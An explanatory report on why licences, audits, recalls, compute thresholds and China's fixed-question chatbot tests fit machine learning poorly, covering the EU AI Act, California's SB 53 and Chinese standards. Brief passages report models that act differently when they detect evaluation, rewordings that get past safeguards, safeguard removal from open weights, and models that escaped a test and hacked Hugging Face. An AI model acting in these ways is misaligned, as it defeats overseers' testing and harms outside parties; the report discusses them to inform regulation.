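# Which Regulatory Instruments Fail on Which Technical Properties of Machine Learning

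## What product regulation assumes, and four properties of machine learning

Product regulation is the law governments use to try to keep dangerous or defective goods from harming people. Governments developed most of it for physical goods such as medicines, cars, food and electrical appliances, and nearly every sector uses the same few instruments: licences, audits, recalls, labels, disclosure duties and liability. Lawmakers in China, the European Union and the United States now apply those instruments to artificial intelligence (AI), which today mostly means machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer.

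Each instrument rests on an assumption about the thing it regulates. The assumption is usually too obvious to state for a car or a drug, but for a machine learning model it may be false, or true only as long as nobody tries to evade the rule.

### What each instrument needs

Licensing requires a product that the regulator can identify before anyone sells it. A drug company applies for permission to sell one compound, at stated doses, made by a stated process. The regulator studies that compound, and the tablet in the pharmacy two years later contains the same one. If the company changes the formula, it has to apply again.

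Audits depend on sampling. An inspector can learn about a large batch of tablets by testing a few dozen, because the same process made them all. Crash testers draw conclusions about every car of a type from only a handful. This works because the cars are alike and because similar crashes have similar results. A body shell that protects the driver at 60 kilometres an hour will almost certainly do so at 50, so there is no need to test every speed.

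A recall requires that the maker be able to reach every unit. Cars carry serial numbers and governments keep registers of owners, so the maker can write to the owners and repair the fault at a dealer. Some owners ignore the letter, but the maker still knows roughly how many faulty cars remain on the road, and owners have not added to that number by copying their cars.

A warning label works only if it stays with the product. The warning on a medicine reaches the patient because the medicine comes in its labelled box. People sometimes move pills into unmarked bottles, but each time this affects only one household.

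A disclosure duty works only if somebody can check the disclosure. A laboratory can analyse a tablet and compare the result with the ingredients on the packet. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran. Engineers exposed the company's false figures by measuring the cars' emissions on the open road.

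Liability, the duty to pay for harm, needs a cause that a court can trace. When brakes fail, investigators recover the part, find the crack and follow it back to a bad casting at a particular supplier.

### Four properties of a trained model

A developer is a company that makes a model by training it. The developer's software runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, and changes every number in the model slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With w for the numbers, L for the error on an example x, and η for a small step size, one update is w ← w − η∇L(w, x). After an enormous number of updates, the developer stops and has a file of learned numbers, called the weights, and a fairly short program for running them.

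A model's weights can be copied exactly, like any other file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever has the file can run the model. Some developers let anyone download it (an open-weight model), while others keep it on servers that they or a cloud partner control and sell access over the internet (a hosted model). The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. It could now delete its own download page and ask Hugging Face, a site that stores model files, to do the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, judge that such removals create real obstacles for casual users. But anyone who had saved the file could still modify and share it. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can roll out a fix to every user at once.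 Research on managing open-weight models is at an early stage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring how models spread.

A language model has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. It takes in text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs just ten tokens long. A tester who had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10^20. Most of those inputs are gibberish, but the count still matters because a test on one phrasing is poor evidence about similar phrasings, whereas a car body's test result at one speed carries over to the next. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rewordings of a harmful request got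 past safeguards, the measures developers add to stop a model from giving harmful help. They also describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

A finished model carries no readable record of its training data. Its final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the adjustments made in training, and the individual adjustments can't be recovered from that sum. If a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained on her book, she can ask the model to summarize it, but a good summary may draw on reviews of the book. A bad summary doesn't show that the book was left out, because training on it may have left little trace. Language models do sometimes reproduce stretches of training text word for word, which is evidence that the text was in the data, but failure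 to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that it was not.

An outsider also cannot settle the matter by repeating the training, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer knows what material it used but often has legitimate reasons not to disclose it, such as trade secrets and security. Not disclosing it can also hide the use of unlicensed material.

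This opacity extends beyond data. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it harder to prove in court what caused a harm. Even if the system's workings were clearer, responsibility would still be spread across the developer, the deployer (the firm that puts the model into a product or service) and the user.

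The last property is that behaviour depends on elicitation, which means drawing a behaviour or capability out of a model through prompts, tools, extra running time or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A model that fails a hard mathematics problem when it has to answer instantly may succeed, with the same weights, if it can first generate pages of intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this extra running time in mathematics, software engineering and science. Fine-tuning can also do damage that standard tests miss. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

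Elicitation is a separate problem from the number of inputs. Sampling more inputs improves coverage of how a model behaves today, but it does not show what people will be able to get out of the same weights next year with better tools. A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous skill shows only that these testers could not do it with this much effort, not that the skill is absent. Drug effects vary with dose and patient too, but an approved tablet does not become stronger as users' tools improve. Models may also distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently in each. This resembles the Volkswagen case, but it can happen without an engineer planning it.

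Bengio and colleagues point out that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### Technical AI governance

Two papers with overlapping authors, one from 2024 and one from 2025, turned this mismatch into a research subject. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, read the EU's AI Act, two American policy documents and two Chinese regulations, worked out which technical tools each text took for granted, and compared those with what researchers could actually build. They found gaps in every area they examined:

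- On data, outsiders without access to a model's internals had few ways to learn what was in the training set.
- On computing power, the EU and the United States both wanted to hear about large training runs, and nobody had a method for verifying that one was under way.
- Every jurisdiction wanted risk evaluations of models. For many kinds of risk none existed, and researchers disputed how far to trust the rest.
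- Detecting AI-generated content that carried no hidden marker was difficult.

The authors also argued that governments employed too few people who could tell when a rule presupposed a tool that did not exist.

The companion paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), named the field of technical AI governance, which consists of technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can identify where governments need to step in, help them choose between instruments by showing which would work, and improve their options by supplying a missing mechanism, such as a way for outside auditors to test a model thoroughly without seeing inside it. The paper sorts open problems on a grid of six capacities (assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring) and the things they apply to (data,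 computing power, models and deployment).

According to the paper, solving every problem on the grid would not solve AI governance. Many of the tools are speculative, and some could serve surveillance as easily as safety. Goals can also conflict, since giving auditors wide access to a model makes it harder to secure.

Later work suggests that the gap is narrower than it first appears, at least in ordinary cases. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) corrects its earlier version's complaint that nobody can document every item in a trillion-token training set. Such documentation is indeed impossible, but the AI Act requires only a summary. The difficulty comes later, in what a deployer has to verify. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run and found commercial products for 15 of them. Those mechanisms are mature against ordinary threats but weak against sophisticated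 ones, and few are open to independent audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a similar split for chips. Existing cloud records and customer checks are enough for EU-style reporting and licensing rules, but verifying a treaty between rival powers would need mechanisms still in early research.

### A three-step scale

A plain verdict of "works" or "doesn't work" would lose that distinction, so the scale has a middle step.

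- "Holds" means that the property leaves the instrument's assumption true, or near enough that a regulator could enforce the rule much as it would for a car.
- "Weakened" means that the instrument still works on honest or careless parties, or works at extra cost, but a determined party can slip past it or the regulator cannot confirm the result.
- "Fails" means that the property makes the assumption false, and neither money nor goodwill can repair it with present tools.

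Each grade applies to one instrument paired with one property. A recall can fail on copying when the model is open-weight but work when the model is hosted. The grades cover only technology. A shortage of inspectors is a serious problem for an agency, but it doesn't affect the grades because a larger budget can fix it. Research can also change a grade.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

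The AI Act is the broadest test of these instruments so far. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products by other firms. The Act calls the party that places a model or system on the market its provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

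These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. They apply wherever the company has its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out. The European Commission publishes the text in force, and four of its articles matter most:

- *Article 91* lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance.
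- *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, evaluate a model when that information falls short, or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through the provider's online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The text does not name weights, though the phrase looks wide enough to cover them.
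- *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply; a recall aims at copies already in users' hands.
- *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is therefore the ceiling for any company with turnover below €500 million.

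The Commission's "requests" under Article 93 are in practice orders, because Article 101 makes refusal punishable. Article 101 also covers breaches of the Act's other rules, withheld or misleading information, and denial of access for an evaluation. A provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. These powers still depend on the old assumptions of product regulation. Article 91 works only as far as somebody can check the answers, Article 92 relies on tests that represent the model's wider behaviour, and a recall under Article 93 assumes that the provider can reach the copies.

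The European Commission has started with milder measures and describes technical dialogues with providers as its first tool of choice. The first formal information requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

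Too few staff may limit enforcement sooner than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

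## Duties triggered by training compute

The AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk start at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computers carry out while training a model. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine before anybody has tested them, so it works even though nobody can test every input. Its weakness is that it also assumes the amount of computation in training determines what a model can do.

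### The thresholds as written

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The systemic-risk duties then apply, including reporting serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and Annex XIII of the Act lets the Commission designate a model below it, on grounds such as test results or the number of users. Under recital 111, the total includes the computation for pretraining (the long first phase, mostly on general text), for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning.

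Often one firm trains a model and another modifies it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the second firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25. If the second firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model was one with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold. Hardly any fine-tuning of a large model comes near these amounts, so the duties normally stay with the original developer. That is reasonable when a firm adapts a model to its own customer service. The threshold works less well for open-weight models, because someone with a copy can remove the safeguards using little compute, without anyone new becoming responsible.

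California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026. Its reach depends on three definitions, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces:

- A "frontier model" is a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls general-purpose) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.
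- A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer unless its own computation also passes 10^26.

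California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. Under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, these companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their frontier models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is small compared with the EU's 3% of turnover.

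New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. Unlike SB 53, the bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

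### How to estimate the figure

For most language models a single multiplication gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the weights. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's.

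Anyone with the two inputs can do this calculation, but the developer of a hosted model may publish neither. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those active weights should be counted. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active weights gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. An outsider who mistakenly counted all the weights would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation further because the model generates much of its own training material, which also takes computation.

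### Why a fixed line drifts

Researchers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability by improving data, model designs and training procedures. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model that puts many tests on one scale, so they could compare old and new AI models even if the two had never been evaluated on the same test. They estimate that the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

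At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 6^t after t years. The requirement falls to 10^25 when t = ln 10 / ln 6, which is about 1.29 years, or 15 months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which stretches the interval to 25 months. On the faster estimate, a developer in December 2026 could use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. These rates are averages over many abilities, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

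Limits on computing power probably wouldn't stop pretraining methods from improving. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the research took more compute than they indicate, and they also leave out anything closed laboratories have discovered.

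The computation needed for a given capability is falling, but the largest developers have been using more of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites frontier training compute as doubling about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, concludes that regulators who use such thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold.

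Compute thresholds drift in two ways that call for opposite corrections. A government worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, has to lower its threshold every year, because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute. A government that wants to watch only the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses work by Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would keep the AI Office's caseload manageable, but it would also exempt models that are more capable than those the original threshold was meant to catch. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

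### Distillation and running time

Algorithmic progress takes years to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a hundred. A developer can get a large part of that saving at once through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". These outputs can include worked solutions, corrections and sometimes the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, so they can give the student far more information per token than ordinary text, which shows only one continuation of each sentence. The student usually stays weaker than the teacher but may come close on the tasks covered by its training data. By the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate, training it can use a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

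The thresholds are unclear on whether the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total. The EU's recital includes the generation of synthetic data, which should cover the computation the teacher uses to produce the student's training data, but it doesn't list the much larger amount used to train the teacher. SB 53 counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a student trained from scratch is arguably not a modification.

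Extra running time also gets around the training-compute threshold, whether a model uses it to reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work for hours with tools. If a model finds a flaw in a program on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Repeated attempts help most where successes are easy to recognise, as they often are in hacking.

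Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found effects of this kind in its tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit in a test changed how capable an agent appeared and how hard a task it could finish. On one simulated network for practising attacks, no model finished with a limit under 30 million tokens, so a tester who set a lower limit would have recorded a failure.

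That budget is tiny compared with training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, so generating 30 million tokens with a model that has 100 billion active weights requires about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. Adding this to the training total would not noticeably change it, even when the extra compute determines whether the model succeeds at a task. *Beyond Training* compared the EU's threshold with the one in a revoked American executive order and with Britain's non-statutory approach, and found that none attached any duty to the compute used to run a model. As an illustration, the paper describes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts and reason for longer.

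### Kaplan's figures and SB 53

These problems can also arise at the frontier, because evidence published on 4 December 2026 suggests that the most capable models are not always among those that use the most training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it roughly comparable with the total that SB 53 uses.

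SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. A developer needs only one model above the line to be a frontier developer, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. The definition also covers a developer that has started a run it intends to take past 10^26, even before the run ends. If either condition is met, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

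But nearly all of a frontier developer's duties concern its frontier models, including the risk framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. According to the official analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models that don't meet the compute threshold. A Claude model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, counting everything since the start of pretraining, is not a frontier model, and its release requires no transparency report even if it outperforms every model above the threshold. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold.

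Incident reporting has the same gap. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. If a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP did the same thing, SB 53 would not require its developer to report it as a frontier-model incident.

Whether a model is a frontier model can also depend on how it was made from an earlier one. If Anthropic made a smaller release by further training a model already above the line, the earlier computation counts and the release is a frontier model. If Anthropic instead distilled the earlier model into a new one, the earlier computation probably doesn't count. Outsiders can't tell which Claude models are frontier models, because "most" doesn't identify any of them. If no Claude model had ever crossed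 the line and Anthropic planned no run that would, it would have no duties under the Act. That seems unlikely, but the public figures don't rule it out.

Kaplan was replying to a proposal to measure something else. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The loss is a model's average surprise at the next token in a text it hasn't seen:

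loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A lower loss means better prediction. Unlike training compute, it registers algorithmic progress in pretraining.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) relays Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, while o3, which had much more training in reasoning, scored 149. The tests used different settings for different models, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025,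 but Radar Digital reports that measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration.

Developers would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 70 units, the loss is 0.70 for the model that splits it into 100 tokens and 0.54 for the one that splits it into 130. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring safety problems of its own.

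### The case for a compute line anyway

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the best initial filter available. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. A regulator can therefore learn about a model months before release, at almost no cost, and doesn't need to measure compute again after every small fine-tune. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the threshold and to use other measures alongside it.

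It is hard to find another measure with these advantages. Capability tests need skilled testers, time and a model that is at least partly trained. But the compute figure is easy to check only if the developer reports it honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, American and British regimes all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent means of verifying it. The threshold is also weakened because the finished weights contain no record of the training run.

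The defence fits the EU's law better than California's, because a first filter can tolerate mistakes only if someone can correct them. In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed. SB 53 has no such power. The legislature removed a provision in an earlier draft that let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. Elicitation weakens a compute threshold that has a fallback, but the regulator can still catch a model that proves more capable than its training compute suggested. A fixed threshold with no fallback fails, because later training and longer running time can change what a model does without moving it across the threshold. Even without those changes, algorithmic progress would make the threshold less useful over time.

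### Other triggers and the research they need

The smallest reform is to keep the compute threshold and update it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would catch about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This solves the caseload problem but doesn't address a fixed danger that takes less compute to create over time. Kaplan's figures suggest that it could also miss frontier models.

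To adjust a compute threshold for algorithmic progress, regulators need a better estimate of how fast algorithms are improving. After three years, thresholds based on the sixfold and threefold yearly estimates would differ by a factor of eight. Researchers could narrow this gap if developers confidentially gave them the training compute and test results of successive models. They would need separate estimates for dangerous skills such as hacking. One sign of success would be two independent teams each predicting, a year ahead and to within a factor of two, how much compute a given skill will take.

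A trigger based on the company avoids much of the problem with individual models. If a developer's size or research spending brought all its models under the law, it would have to file the same report for a Claude release at 8 × 10^25 FLOP as for one at 2 × 10^26. SB 53 already uses revenue, but only as a second test after compute, and according to the Assembly analysis, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections. Revenue is also a poor measure of a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell yet. Spending on AI research, including rented computing power, would be a better measure. Developing it is mostly accounting work, which will have succeeded when an auditor who sees only the books of a company and its affiliates classifies the company the same way it classifies itself. A company-based trigger would still miss a small group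 that fine-tunes powerful open weights.

California may drop the size test for some duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing through training and deployment. Dropping the test would remove the incentive to stay just under a threshold, but it would also remove the regulator's means of deciding where to look first.

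Adding up all the compute a model uses at running time would mislead regulators, because a popular chatbot answering millions of easy questions uses an enormous amount without becoming more dangerous. The relevant measure is how much compute a user can apply to one task. A model's host can meter and limit this, but nobody can do so for downloaded weights. A legal limit would need a reliable curve, for each kind of harm, showing how the success rate changes with the compute used. AISI's experiments are a start. It would be a sign of progress if researchers could test a new model with little compute and predict, within a stated margin, how it will perform with a hundred times as much.

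A capability trigger tests most directly for what the law is meant to control, and Anthropic's own proposal leans toward one. Radar Digital describes the proposal as combining the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI development that AI itself carries out, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Such a trigger would cover a distilled model or an efficient newcomer that compute thresholds miss. But a developer wouldn't know for certain that it was covered until training was well advanced, which conflicts with California's preference for early determinations, and a dangerous model would go unregulated if the tests failed to draw out its skills. Before lawmakers could rely on a capability trigger, separate teams testing the same model would have to agree, nearly always, on which side of the line it falls, and few of the models they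 cleared should cross that line within a year as users find better ways of running them.

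## Permission to release based on a fixed test: China

China already makes the release of a chatbot depend on how it performs in tests. A company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public must first satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), that the service gives acceptable answers. The duty to file depends on the audience, and the rules contain no compute threshold. This system is closer to drug licensing than anything in the EU's or California's rules for general-purpose models, and like drug testing, it relies on sampling.

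### Who files and who tests

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing from providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, these include nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

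Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through this process, and found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that it works as a licence, although on paper it could be mere registration. A company submits a report on its own tests, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data, and opens test accounts so that officials can try the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but some repeat these steps for a long time. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds no explicit legal basis for these rounds of consultation and testing with local offices.

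By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of successful filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, open to products that call a model somebody else has already filed. There were 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the regulator accepted nearly 500 more in ten months. Outsiders can't calculate a pass rate because the regulator doesn't publish unsuccessful attempts.

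### What the standard asks for

The tests that companies run on themselves follow GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. It succeeded a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The "T" marks a recommended standard, and most of the numbers stand in an appendix "for reference", but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers* describes the standard as the de facto benchmark for filing. It contains three main numerical tests:

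- For general content, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates it at least monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- For refusals, the developer builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the legitimate ones.
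- For training data, inspectors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

The 5% limit on wrong refusals is sensible, because without it a model could pass the refusal test by refusing everything.

Local officials often want better results than these. Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, reports that the technology company NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. The regulator then runs its own tests and doesn't publish their content.

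The 31 risks start with subversion of state power and go on to discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None specifically names help with biological weapons or hacking. TC260-003 did tell developers to pay attention to such dangers, but Bit Wise found that the 2024 draft had dropped the passage. The refusal test covers only the political and discrimination risks, so the standard is mainly a tool of censorship. Its statistics still matter to other governments, because the same arithmetic would apply to any licence that depends on a fixed set of questions.

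### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model does far better than the standard requires and answers 2,000 independent questions without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^2000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / 2000 ≈ 3 / 2000 = 0.15%

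At ten million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.15% means 15,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. Computers can easily run the prompts, but judging the answers at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software can judge them much faster, but if it misses one failure in five, testers need 3.75 million trials for the same assurance.

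The standard's actual pass mark is much lower. A model can fail 100 questions out of 1,000 and still pass, even though its true failure rate on questions of this kind could be nearly 12%. Developers are supposed to choose questions that can provoke bad answers, so this rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary prompts. Estimating failures per day from a test score would require knowing how often real users ask such questions.

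A model can also meet the overall pass mark while failing every question on one subject. The bank needs only 20 questions on breaches of privacy, so a random draw of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point.

A tolerance of this size may be workable for censorship, because one unwelcome answer about history is a small problem for the authorities and the service's keyword filters may catch it. The same tolerance would make no sense for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, since a single good answer might be enough for them to succeed.

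### When real prompts differ from the test

Even three million trials without a failure support the one-in-a-million figure only if testers sample each kind of prompt as often as it occurs in real use. Suppose that 1% of real prompts come from long conversations, that the test contains only single questions, and that the model fails on half the prompts in long conversations. The model's true failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 50,000 failures a day at ten million prompts a day, and asking more single questions would never reveal these failures.

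The trials also have to be independent. A tester might make 2,000 prompts by wording each of 200 questions in ten ways. If the model treats all ten versions alike, the test contains only 200 independent trials, and a result with no failures still leaves open a failure rate of 1.5%. Models sometimes react differently to a rewording, so the effective number of independent trials is somewhere between 200 and 2,000. The tester can't estimate it without studying how the failures cluster.

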